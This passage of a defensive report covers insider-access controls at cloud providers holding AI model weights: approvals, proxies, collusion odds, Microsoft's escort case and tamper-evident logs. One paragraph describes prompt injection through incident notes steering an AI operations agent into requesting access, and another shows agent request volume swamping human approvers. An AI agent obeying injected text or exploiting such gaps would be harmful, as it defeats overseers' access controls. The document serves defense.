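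Such a list soon reveals accumulated roles. People gain permissions as they change jobs, join projects and cover for absent colleagues, and they don't complain about having too many. AWS says it updates group membership automatically when employees change roles. This automation works well for permissions that come with a job, but probably less well for those granted by hand for a three-week project. The reviewer should look for permissions that don't match the person's current job and for any they haven't used in months.

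Duties are harder to divide in small teams. If three engineers keep a service running around the clock, each may need to do everything, so a list of permissions will show the same conflict for all three, and each will have a good reason for it. The code review history is more informative. When two engineers approve nearly all of each other's changes, often within a minute or two, the second approval is a weak check. The team can borrow reviewers from a neighboring team, although they will understand the code less well. Barrett and colleagues describe the same tension in choosing an auditor, who needs enough context to understand an action and enough independence to judge it.

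A shared manager can defeat a division of duties that looks perfect on the list. If one employee handles storage and another holds keys, a manager above both can tell each of them what to do. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or a senior colleague. To find these cases, the reviewer has to add each person's chain of managers to the list and look for the lowest manager the two sides share. Everyone shares a chief executive, so the aim is to make the lowest shared manager senior enough that an odd instruction from them would stand out. A customer could reasonably ask who that manager is for AWS's separate control and monitoring teams.

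A review can miss the administrators of the identity system, which records who may do what, because they may be listed as having no access to storage, keys or code. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the problem with an imaginary user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, a reviewer must check whether he has permission, whether he can change who has permission, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. A reviewer who follows this chain will usually find a few administrators who could give themselves any combination in the matrix.

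An identity administrator could grant a permission and remove it before the next review. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who removes the review rule from a code repository, adds a change and then restores the rule. A quarterly list of permissions would look the same before and after. The reviewer therefore needs the history of changes to permissions and rules as well as their current state, and that history must come from a log that identity administrators cannot edit.

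## Granting temporary access with a second person's approval

Where one person could do harm in a single step, as with a host login, providers rely on two other rules. Under just-in-time access, staff must request the privilege for each task, and software withdraws it after a set time. Under two-person control, a second authorized person must approve the request.

NIST calls two-person control "dual authorization" and lists it as AC-3(2) in its catalog of controls. The provider chooses which commands need approval from two authorized people before they run. The catalog has similar entries for system changes and audit records. All three are optional additions to basic controls, so a certified provider may not apply them to customers' data.

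### One request from start to finish

Suppose the storage service that holds the AI developer's weights starts returning errors at 2 a.m., and the engineer on call wants to log in to one of its servers.

Engineers must become eligible for temporary access long before they need it. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* explains that they must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval before they receive a service team account. They lose their eligibility automatically if they miss the annual training or regular rescreening. The account carries no administrator privileges, and engineers can use it to request only those that fit their role. Google has a similar arrangement, which it calls eligible membership.

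An employee who needs access files a request and gives a reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google accepts only a reason that refers to an ongoing production emergency. Anyone can invent a plausible reason, so Barrett and colleagues prefer a ticket or incident number that software can check. The software can confirm that the ticket is open and assigned to the employee and, in a support case, that the requested data belongs to the customer who opened it. An insider can still get past these checks by waiting for a real incident or causing a small one.

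Lockbox, Microsoft's access request system, automatically rejects requests that fall outside the engineer's role or are for too long a period. The rest need approval, which for Microsoft 365, the company's office software service, comes from a manager. At Google, approval comes from another person authorized to verify the request.

The time limit starts when the approver agrees. Google's grants typically last less than a day. Microsoft doesn't state its maximum, but its remote desktop sessions for Microsoft 365 disconnect after 15 idle minutes and end after 24 hours. These limits leave ample time for a theft, since copying a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

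The approval also determines which commands she can run. In Microsoft's example, an engineer working on the email service might be able to look up a mailbox but not change it. Read-only access prevents sabotage and many accidents, but it doesn't protect the AI developer's weights if she can read them.

Software removes the privilege when the time is up, so nobody has to remember to. NIST warns that removing someone from a group may have no effect until the next time they try to open a file. A provider should therefore test whether expiry also ends sessions and closes open files.

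Someone reviews the access afterwards. A Google security team audits every grant for the company's most critical services. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that go through the past week's emergency access at their weekly meeting, where a colleague may notice that someone keeps opening a resource he doesn't need. A central team can spot patterns that span several teams, and can set tripwires that few engineers know about. Google can also use the reviews to find tasks that still require special access and build safer tools for them.

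Temporary access is most useful against an outsider with a stolen account. If an engineer needs a privilege for five hours a week, she holds it 3 percent of the time, and a thief who takes over her account at any other time has to request it and get it approved. Temporary access protects less against the engineer herself, because she can choose when to request the privilege.

### Limiting what an approved engineer can do

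An approved engineer with an ordinary login can run almost any command, so an approver who agrees to "investigate storage errors" can't know what the engineer will do next. A safe proxy is a tool that narrows the approval to a limited set of commands. It runs them on the engineer's behalf, and checks and records each one.

Google has published the workings of one such tool, the Tool Proxy. If an engineer wants to stop a program running on Borg, this is what happens:

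1. She types the usual command, preceded by the name and address of the proxy.
2. The proxy records the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is risky, the proxy holds it and waits for someone in a separate group of leads to approve it.
4. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and sends her the result.

The servers refuse administrative commands from anywhere else, except in an emergency. Safe commands, such as checking how much memory a program uses, can run without approval.

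A proxy can also limit how fast an engineer works. Michael Czapiński and Rainer Wolafka, two Google engineers, note in *Zero Touch Prod* (2019) that this prevents someone from copying or changing users' data in bulk. It could also be a strong protection for model weights, because the files are so large. At a limit of five megabytes an hour, an engineer could still do a good deal of debugging, but copying a terabyte would take more than 20 years.

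Google's engineers argued for these tools mainly on reliability grounds. Czapiński and Wolafka calculate that if each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has less than a 1.4 percent chance of causing at least one. For the 1,400 engineers needed for 100 services, the chance is over 75 percent. Google estimated from a sample of its incident reports that its program of automation and safe proxies could have prevented or softened about 13 percent of the outages it considered. Security teams seeking funding for these controls may find that figure more persuasive than the threat of a rare theft.

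Proxies have weaknesses too. They cost money to maintain, and a failure can block work across many systems. A proxy's policy may also permit too much. For example, Google's published sample lets administrators run any Borg command once a lead approves it, so a harmful command will run if the lead doesn't spot it. An intruder might also try to take over the proxy itself, though Google says the proxy runs nothing under its own authority, which limits what the intruder would gain.

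Google has replaced most logins with narrow, purpose-built tools for predictable tasks and safe proxies for the rest. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep full logins, with a second person's approval, because they debug problems too complex for the tools or proxies. Host login is one of the two worst paths to the AI developer's weights, so a customer should ask how many people are on those teams.

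### How the three largest providers compare

Google calls its controls on staff access No Persons. They combine temporary membership, two-person approval and safe proxies, and services can adopt them to different degrees. Microsoft's closest equivalent is Lockbox together with secure admin workstations, the locked-down laptops that its engineers must use. AWS publishes much less about how its approvals work.

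| | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without a request | None for services with the strictest settings | None to customer content by default | Limited to the time when a task needs it |
| Approver | Another authorized person | An authorized reviewer; a manager for Microsoft 365 | More than one person, for "sensitive operations" |
| Time limit | Typically less than a day | A maximum, not stated | Short-lived credentials, length not stated |
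| Commands | A defined set, through safe proxies | Restricted by role and approved request | Limited operations that do not disclose customer data |
| Engineer's computer | Trusted device and security key | Secure admin workstation and a second proof of identity | Up-to-date, secure workstation and hardware token |

Google says that its staff can't access customer data without another person's approval, but the same document lists that approval as a condition only "if required by the tools". The strictest No Persons settings cover Google's most critical services and many others. Google gives the customer products Filestore and Cloud SQL as examples and says it is still working to make adoption easier. The AI developer needs to know how these controls apply to the particular services that store and run its model.

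Microsoft's workstations have disabled USB ports, no email, limited web browsing and a short list of permitted programs. Microsoft presents them elsewhere as a way to curb credential theft, and they probably do more against outsiders than insiders. They would have blocked the USB drive that Muneeb Akhter used at Opexus. But an engineer with enough access could make a server send the weights to storage that he rents under another name, without copying them to his laptop. To stop that, the provider has to restrict where its servers can send data.

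By the time of its November 2025 security report, Microsoft required locked-down devices for all production access. It also required just-in-time access to the systems on which it writes and builds software, and said it had "reduced" standing administrative access to them, which suggests that some remained. These systems matter because an insider would use them to start a harmful software update.

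AWS doesn't specify which operations count as sensitive, who approves them or how long a credential lasts. Its controls may be as strict as its competitors', but a customer can't tell from AWS's statement and should ask for those three details.

### How much collusion weakens the second approval

An insider can defeat two-person control with the help of a dishonest approver. The calculations below use invented figures to illustrate how much protection remains. These figures are not estimates of how many cloud engineers are corrupt or careless.

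Suppose 200 people are eligible to request and approve access to the weights, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt. The expected number of corrupt insiders is 200 × 1/1,000, or 0.2. If access didn't require a second person's approval, a corrupt insider could act alone.

If access requires a second person's approval, a corrupt insider needs a corrupt colleague to approve it. The chance that any two given people are both corrupt is one in a million, but 200 people form 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, so the expected number of corrupt pairs is about 0.02. That is a tenth of the expected number of corrupt individuals, a reduction well worth having, though far smaller than the thousandfold reduction that "one in a million" might suggest.

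The number of possible pairs falls roughly with the square of the group's size. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size, or 20 eligible people, leaves 190 pairs and reduces the expected number of corrupt pairs about a hundredfold, to about 0.0002.

The calculation so far assumes that people are corrupt or honest from the start and don't influence each other. But a real insider can bribe, threaten or befriend a colleague. If a quarter of corrupt insiders recruit someone honest, they add 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 corrupt pairs, more than twice as many as arise by chance. If nearly all of them do, the approval rule achieves almost nothing. Recruiting is risky because the colleague may report it, but an insider who has worked with someone for years can judge that risk better than a stranger could.

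Providers should also assign approvers automatically rather than let engineers choose their own. If software picks one of the other 199 people at random, a corrupt engineer's request reaches his one accomplice about once in 200 tries, and honest people see the rest. If he picks the approver himself, he can send every request to the accomplice. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Preventing collusion this way is harder at night, when few people are working. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a 14-person team with two people on call at a time, so an insider on that team would usually know well in advance who would be on duty with him.

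A single attacker may also supply both approvals. Barrett and colleagues point out that the requester and approver usually work on the same kind of company-managed computer, so an intruder who can break into one can often break into both. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm the action on a hardened phone. This step protects against compromised computers but does nothing by itself against a dishonest employee, who will confirm his own request.

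### How much inattention weakens it

An honest approver may approve a request without reading it. If approvers examine 30 percent of requests and spot half of the bad ones they examine, they catch 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent of bad requests and approve the rest.

On these numbers, inattention is a much bigger problem than collusion. Of the 0.2 corrupt insiders expected among the 200 staff, 0.17 would get a single bad request past an honest approver, more than eight times the 0.02 corrupt pairs. An insider doesn't need an accomplice if a busy colleague will approve the request without checking it, and if he can choose the approver, he will choose someone who never checks.

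Approvers would catch 50 percent of bad requests, up from 15 percent, if they examined every request. If they only improved enough to spot 90 percent of the bad ones among the requests they already examine, they would catch 27 percent overall.

The number of approvals also matters. If a theft takes five separately approved commands, and each has an independent 85 percent chance of approval, the theft succeeds 44 percent of the time. If one approval opens a login that allows all five, it succeeds 85 percent of the time. The real benefit of separate approvals is probably smaller, because the same tired approver may see all five requests, and each may look harmless alone.

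Barrett and colleagues don't report how often approvers make mistakes, but they explain from experience at Google why approvals go wrong. Approvers can face pressure from senior colleagues. Audits can also become a formality, and emergency access can become routine, unless the organization takes both seriously. They consider an approval system of little value if the people in it can't say no.

They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all approvals. They also favor narrow commands, because an approver can judge "delete this file" with more confidence than "grant administrator access". This assumes the approver understands the command, which a supervisor without the right technical skills may not. A provider could measure how often approvers wrongly accept requests by occasionally sending them a fake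 one that they ought to refuse.

### Approvals that key hardware enforces

In most approval systems, software decides whether two people have agreed, and whoever administers the software might be able to fake an approval. For encryption keys, a provider can instead have the approvals checked by a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that stores the keys and performs encryption. The HSM runs certain commands only if at least *m* of *n* authorized people have signed them, which is called *m*-of-*n*, or quorum, approval.

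AWS's *Internal communication security* describes two-person approval in AWS's key service. One operator writes a command and signs it with a private key, and another operator signs the same command. The hardware security module (HSM) looks up each signer's public key, verifies both signatures, and checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command, for example "two members of this role". If one signature is missing, the command fails. AWS says it designed these commands so that no single operator can change the HSMs' critical protections.

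The choice of *m* and *n* is a trade-off between resisting collusion and tolerating absence. Moving from a 2-of-5 rule to a 3-of-5 rule raises the number of corrupt operators needed from two to three, but lowers the number who can be away from three to two. With the same illustrative 1-in-1,000 chance as before that an operator is corrupt, the probability that five operators include at least two corrupt ones is about one in 100,000, and the probability that they include at least three is about one in 100 million.

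The quorum rules don't cover everyday decryption. When the storage service needs the data key for the AI developer's weights, it sends the HSM a request through an automated session, and no human signs it. Quorum approval therefore stops a rogue operator from weakening the HSM, but it doesn't stop an insider who can act as the storage service from getting the key. The HSM also stores the list of operators and the quorum rules, so a careful auditor will ask how many signatures it takes to change either.

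Customers who rent their own dedicated HSMs from AWS can set a quorum rule for the officers who administer them.

### Emergency access

Waiting for approval can make an outage worse. According to iTnews' *Microsoft automates cloud access management for engineers*, operations staff at Microsoft once couldn't reboot failing systems until an incident manager approved it, and they restored service quickly after getting permission. Three Microsoft developers built the first version of Lockbox partly to prevent such delays. It let engineers run specific recovery actions without raising their general permissions. NIST also tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

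Approval systems also break. If engineers need approval to repair the approval system, a fault can lock everyone out. Providers therefore keep some form of emergency access, a path around the normal approvals. Czapiński and Wolafka list what Google's engineers can do when part of the system fails:

- If the approval service is down, they can call its engineers, or ask to act alone and give a reason, which should probably alert security staff.
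- If a system that the proxy depends on is down, they can have the proxy switched to an emergency mode, for example one that stores its logs locally.
- If the proxy itself is down, they can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access to production.

Each fallback gives up some protection, and an insider may know how to trigger one. If he can crash the proxy, he can ask for the broad access the proxy was meant to replace. If logs stay on a machine he controls, he may be able to alter them. A provider should treat a failure of its approval system as a possible attack until someone outside the affected team has investigated it.

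Google lets one person log in to a machine alone only during a lockout. It creates the keys for these logins through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. An outsider with a stolen account can't use them over the network, because someone has to fetch the hardware first. Google doesn't specify how many people that takes. If one person can both fetch a key and use it, nobody can stop the login in advance.

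Google logs a complete transcript of the session whenever someone uses one of these keys. Transcripts can be hard to check. Barrett and colleagues note that a reviewer has to replay full-screen programs to make sense of them, and that sessions sharing a connection can be jumbled together. Transcripts also have to be sent off the machine during the session, because someone with full control of the machine may be able to delete a local copy.

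NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which the provider creates during a crisis and should remove automatically, from "accounts of last resort", which stay available. Google's offline keys are closer to accounts of last resort. They give standing access and are kept in a safe, so the provider should replace them after every use and whenever someone who could reach them leaves.

Barrett and colleagues would restrict emergency access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use, and test the emergency access system regularly. They would allow emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security where the normal rules do not depend on an engineer's location.

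Even when customers have paid for the right to approve access themselves, an emergency can override that right. During an outage, Google lets engineers reach customer data without the customer's approval, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft allows similar exceptions for emergencies and legal reasons.

### AI agents that request access

Google now uses AI agents to investigate outages and sometimes to fix them without human help. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a Google paper on keeping services reliable, requires each agent to have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and to get access only on demand. An agent can't use its developer's standing credentials. A shorter article of the same name (Malesevic and Heiser) adds that agents must meet the same security requirements as people.

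Approval depends on how much autonomy the agent has. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels, from 0 to 4. At level 2, an agent can investigate a problem and carry out a fix, but a human must approve the plan first. At level 3, software approves specific, well-defined actions, and humans often just receive a notice. Google raises an agent's level as it proves reliable. Every proposed action also goes through an automated risk assessment, and the agent must use tools that enforce their own limits. For example, to redirect traffic away from a group of machines, it must use a system that first checks whether the other machines have enough capacity.

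Those checks work better against operational mistakes than against theft. Software can calculate whether the remaining machines can handle the traffic, but it has a much harder time judging whether someone asking to read a customer's file has an honest reason. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also list prompt injection among the risks, in which text tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions. If an AI agent reads incident notes, an insider who can write in them might get the agent to request access that he couldn't get himself.

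Requiring a human to approve every action may not solve this. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step". Requiring approval for each step would give approvers far more requests. Suppose they can examine 30 of 100 requests a day, catch half of the bad ones they examine, and approve everything else. If agents raise the total to 400, the share examined falls from 30 percent to 7.5 percent, and the share of bad requests approved rises from 85 percent to about 96 percent.

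## Supervising engineers who lack clearance: the Pentagon cloud case

A second person's approval gives little protection if that person can't tell what a command will do. For nearly ten years, Microsoft relied on such people to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Engineers in China and other countries diagnosed faults and wrote the commands to fix them. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, then entered the commands. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025, and most of what the public knows about it comes from ProPublica's interviews and the documents it obtained.

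### The citizenship rule and the cost argument

The Defense Department sorts its cloud data into impact levels. Level 2 is for information it could release to the public, levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations, and level 6 is for information classified up to secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, sets the rules for providers. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) allows anyone to work on level 2 systems but only US citizens to work on level 6. At levels 4 and 5, staff must be citizens, US nationals or "US persons", which includes permanent residents. The rule covers access to the systems as well as to the data, so it applies even to engineers who don't open any files.

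This was a problem for Microsoft, which had many of its engineers in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the program manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. He said the extra labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort arrangement, said it let the company "go to market faster".

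Neither man gave figures, and a competitor's statement weakens the cost argument. Google told ProPublica that the staff who support its sensitive government systems meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If that is accurate, at least one large provider found the cost bearable. AWS said that it doesn't use personnel in China to support federal contracts, which doesn't rule out using engineers in other countries.

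Crowley also argued that the government already relied on foreign engineers without knowing it. He had asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on another supplier's product, and the official couldn't say. Crowley had a point, since much of the software that governments buy is written by people in several countries. But a supplier can review and test software before a customer installs it, while a support engineer's command takes effect on a live system as soon as someone enters it.

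### What happened in an escorted session

A typical session, as ProPublica describes it, went like this:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needed technical support.
2. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work.
3. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Teams, Microsoft's video-calling software.
4. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands.
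5. The escort copied and pasted them into the federal system after a limited inspection.

Microsoft says that Lockbox, its access request system, added a review by an employee in the United States, but the company declined to explain how that review worked.

Microsoft hired many of the escorts through staffing companies. One of these, Insight Global, advertised in January 2025 for an escort at $18 to $28 an hour. The main requirement was an active secret clearance, and the advertisement described specific technical skills as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". Many escorts had obtained their clearances while serving in the military.

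An escort at Insight Global, who spoke anonymously, told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. That is 4 to 20 a month per escort, or at most about one each working day. The escorts' full workload was probably larger, because Microsoft engineers in other countries also worked on the department's cloud. But the escort's complaint was that the jobs varied too widely for anyone to learn enough to judge them all.

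### Microsoft's defense and the escorts' doubts

Microsoft's main defense is that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. This is accurate in that escorts entered the commands for them. But when an escort can't judge a command, the engineer who wrote it controls what happens. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" were malicious.

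Microsoft also says that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and to use the specific commands in the government environment. Erickson described their main job as keeping engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. A careful person with little coding experience can do that reasonably well, because a customer's file is often recognizable on a screen, but spotting a command that quietly copies the file elsewhere takes a different skill.

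The other safeguards were audit logs, Lockbox and automated code reviews, and Nair considered the remaining risk minimal. Erickson said that an escort who suspected something would end the session and report it. The anonymous escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The escort was sure that a malicious update would be caught eventually, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

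Erickson helped build the system and still defends it, so his agreement greatly strengthens the evidence for a serious claim that would otherwise rest on one anonymous employee. He thought that an escorted engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that engineers in other countries posed no extra threat. That last point is hard to accept for China, where officials have broad legal authority to collect data and an employee would struggle to refuse them.

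A project manager who helped hire the first escorts, around 2016, also raised concerns that the pay would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to DISA's management.

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used an escort to steal data or plant malicious code. But Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said his intelligence colleagues would have loved such access to another country's systems.

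### Cleared, authorized and technically qualified

Escorts have long accompanied repair staff in restricted government offices. NIST's guidelines for that work, which ProPublica quotes, call for escorts when maintenance workers lack clearances or aren't US citizens. The escorts must be fully cleared, have the right access authorizations and be "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts were fully cleared and presumably had the right authorizations, but according to the escort and Erickson, many weren't technically qualified for the jobs they were supervising.

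The Pentagon's own rules did little to close this gap. The department has a manual that sets experience, training and certification standards for its cybersecurity staff, but DISA did not apply it to commercial providers below level 6, saying it would be too complicated to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains people. DISA does require supervisors to have a deeper background investigation than their subordinates when administrators use just-in-time access to reach customer data at level 5. That makes it more likely that the supervisor is trustworthy, but an honest supervisor can still paste in a harmful command.

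### What the security plan left out

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escort arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan, dated February 28, 2025, that Microsoft had submitted to DISA. Two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who requested access to its government cloud.

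Microsoft did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, nor did it mention China or escorts who worked for staffing companies. A reviewer could easily have pictured an American employee whose background check wasn't finished. In the personnel section of DISA's guide, escorts accompany people such as janitors, who enter server rooms but have no electronic access. A reviewer used to that meaning would have had little reason to think of a remote engineer sending commands.

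John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called it a case of not asking the vendor "the perfect question". One might have expected Kratos, the outside assessor, to ask it. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, as the government's process requires. Microsoft says it demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said that its work determines whether companies document their controls accurately. A plan can pass that check even if it omits the most important fact. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreigners.

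Some officials probably knew about the foreign workforce at the start, since Crowley recalls discussing it with them. By 2025 that knowledge seems to have disappeared. According to ProPublica's podcast about the case, a DISA spokesman asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts, and none had heard of them. DISA acknowledged the practice only after a reporter, following a tip from Microsoft, told the agency to search the plan for the word "escort".

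Reviewers may not block approval even when they notice that something is missing. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, report that FedRAMP authorized another Microsoft government cloud even though federal evaluators had complained in late 2024 about its security documentation and said they lacked confidence in assessing the system's security.

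### How the rules changed

Three days after ProPublica published its first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. The following week, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" there.

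The Pentagon began with a two-week review, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned Chinese nationals from servicing the department's cloud and ordered all its software vendors to find and end any Chinese involvement. The Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* reports that he also required an outside audit of the code Chinese nationals had submitted and a separate investigation into whether they had harmed the systems. The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, which ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025) describes as milder than a "cure notice", a step that can lead to the loss of a contract.

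In July, Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems. But in August his office told ProPublica that escorted foreigners with "view-only" access might be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country. This restriction may achieve less than it appears to, because Microsoft's engineers in China also had no hands-on access, according to both Microsoft and DISA. The same weakness remains if a view-only engineer can still tell the escort what to enter.

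Under the rules that followed in September 2025, escorts must be technically qualified in the particular code, system or technology involved, ProPublica reports. A general IT certificate would probably not be enough for an escort supervising repairs to a storage service. ProPublica also reports that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud. Providers must log who the escort and the engineer were, the country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

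Congress put the ban into law in December 2025. According to ProPublica, it covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Published descriptions differ on whether "from" refers to location or citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, also used citizenship. The difference matters for a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, who could work at levels 4 and 5 under DISA's January 2025 guide. A provider needs to check the enacted wording before assigning staff.

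The law required Hegseth to brief the congressional defense committees on how well the controls work and on any security incidents, first by June 1, 2026, and then annually for three years. No results from the outside audit are public. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

### Judging a claim of supervised access

Other providers may offer supervised access as a safeguard, but customers can't tell from nationality rules alone whether the supervision works. They should ask whether the supervisor can understand, refuse and stop an engineer's commands.

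To judge whether supervisors understand the work they watch, the customer can ask which services each one covers and how the provider tests their knowledge of those services. Few people could assess every command used in a large cloud. The provider can narrow the task with a safe proxy, which runs only scripts that qualified colleagues have already reviewed, so the supervisor only has to judge whether the script suits the repair. If a script is new, the supervisor must be able to read it, because its name is not reliable evidence of what it does.

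It can be hard for an escort earning $18 an hour to refuse a command, especially when it comes from the only engineer who knows how to end an outage. Escorts need a qualified person they can call at any hour and an employer who won't penalize them for the delay. The provider should be able to report how many commands its escorts refused last year and what happened after each refusal. If escorts entered thousands of commands and refused none, they were probably entering them without review.

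Stopping a command takes technical preparation, because ending a video call doesn't stop a script already running on a server. The provider can run a change on a test system first, then on one machine, and give the supervisor a way to cancel it. Backups can often undo a deletion, but no one can recall a file once it has left the provider's systems, so if a command could copy the AI developer's weights, the supervisor has to catch it before it runs.

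## Logging administrative access and asking the customer first

When reviewers, approvers and escorts miss something, investigators depend on the record of what happened. Providers keep detailed logs for their own security teams and show customers a shorter version. They also let customers refuse some staff requests to access customer data.

### What a useful record contains

If an engineer copies the AI developer's weights during a repair, investigators need the log to show who did it, the reason they gave, the file, the command, the time and who approved it. If the log omits the command, copying a file may look the same as checking its size. Investigators also need the approver's name to notice when two colleagues approve all of each other's requests.

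The provider's own log should identify a person, not just a team or role. AWS says it can trace every operator action to the person who performed it. It sends periodic summaries of unusual activity to the operators' managers and its security organization.

### Keeping engineers from changing the record

AWS quickly sends records to a separate store, which keeps engineers from editing them on the server. It also monitors the network and the gateway servers that engineers connect through, so a session missing from one log may still leave a trace in another.

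The separate store has administrators too. According to a mirrored copy of Microsoft's documentation, the company requires its security staff to get temporary approval before they can administer the log stores. It keeps most audit logs for 90 days in one store and 180 days in another. A theft of model weights could easily go unnoticed for longer than that, so the AI developer should keep its own copy of any logs it receives.

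A tamper-evident log lets others detect a change even if an administrator made it. One common design is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, engineer 41 logs in, case 881 | 0000 | 7c1e |
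| 2 | 02:14, engineer 41 copies the weights | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 02:31, engineer 41 logs out | a93f | 52d0 |

The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If the engineer later changes "copies" to "checks" in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes, say, e47b. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a93f, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

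He could also put e47b into entry 3, but then entry 3's own hash would no longer be 52d0. The forgery is still detectable if someone he can't influence has kept a copy of 52d0. Otherwise, he can rebuild the chain from entry 2 onward and it will look valid. The latest hash therefore has to be copied regularly to somewhere the administrators don't control, or carry a signature they can't forge.

CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, calculates a hash for every log file it delivers, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. Every hour it also delivers a signed digest file that lists the hashes from the past hour. Each digest contains the signature of the one before, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. A customer who has switched this on can run a command that checks the newest digest and works backward. This helps the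 customer detect tampering by intruders or its own staff. An AWS insider who could use the signing key might still produce a false digest, though a customer with earlier copies could compare them with the current files.

A hash chain can't show an event that nobody recorded. If the engineer had stopped the logging program at 02:12 and restarted it at 02:20, the chain would contain only his login and logout, and would still be valid. CloudTrail's check can confirm that no log files arrived during a period, but not that there was no activity. A chain also can't show whether the stated reason was true, or whether the person using engineer 41's account was engineer 41.

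Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) describes Data Guardian, under which people living in Europe would approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that hold European customers' data. A tamper-evident ledger would record each access. Microsoft's website still listed Data Guardian as "Coming soon" in May 2026. Customers should ask whether it is available yet, and who outside the operations team keeps the ledger's latest hash.

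### What customers can see

Google's log for customers, Access Transparency, is on by default for every Google Cloud organization, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. Microsoft has a narrower equivalent for its Azure cloud, aimed at governments and regulated industries. Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)*, from July 2024, describes a trial version that customers had to apply for.

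| | Google Access Transparency | Microsoft transparency logs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Job family, employer, office country and current country; no name | Support or operations engineer, and office location; no name |
| Reason | One of five codes, with a case number for support | Not listed |
| Resource | The resource, down to a single file | The subscription (a group of Azure resources) and the service |
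| Command | A general type, such as read or delete | Not listed |
| Time | When the action took place | When access began and the most it could last |
| Approver | A link to the customer's approval, if it gave one | Not listed |

Google's entries are much more useful, but they have limits. One field shows the type of permission the employee had. "DATA_READ" means the employee could have read customer data, but Google Cloud warns that it does not confirm that they did. The entries also omit names, so a customer can't tell whether ten accesses were made by ten people or one. Google now also uses AI support agents, which appear with the job title "Support Agent" and question marks in place of a country.

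Customers don't see every log that Google keeps. Besides logs of customers' own activity and logs of staff access, Google keeps a third kind that records whether the software in production passed its checks, according to a 2020 Google Cloud white paper. Only a central security team at Google monitors this third kind. An insider who used a software update to reach the weights would be more likely to leave traces there than in Access Transparency.

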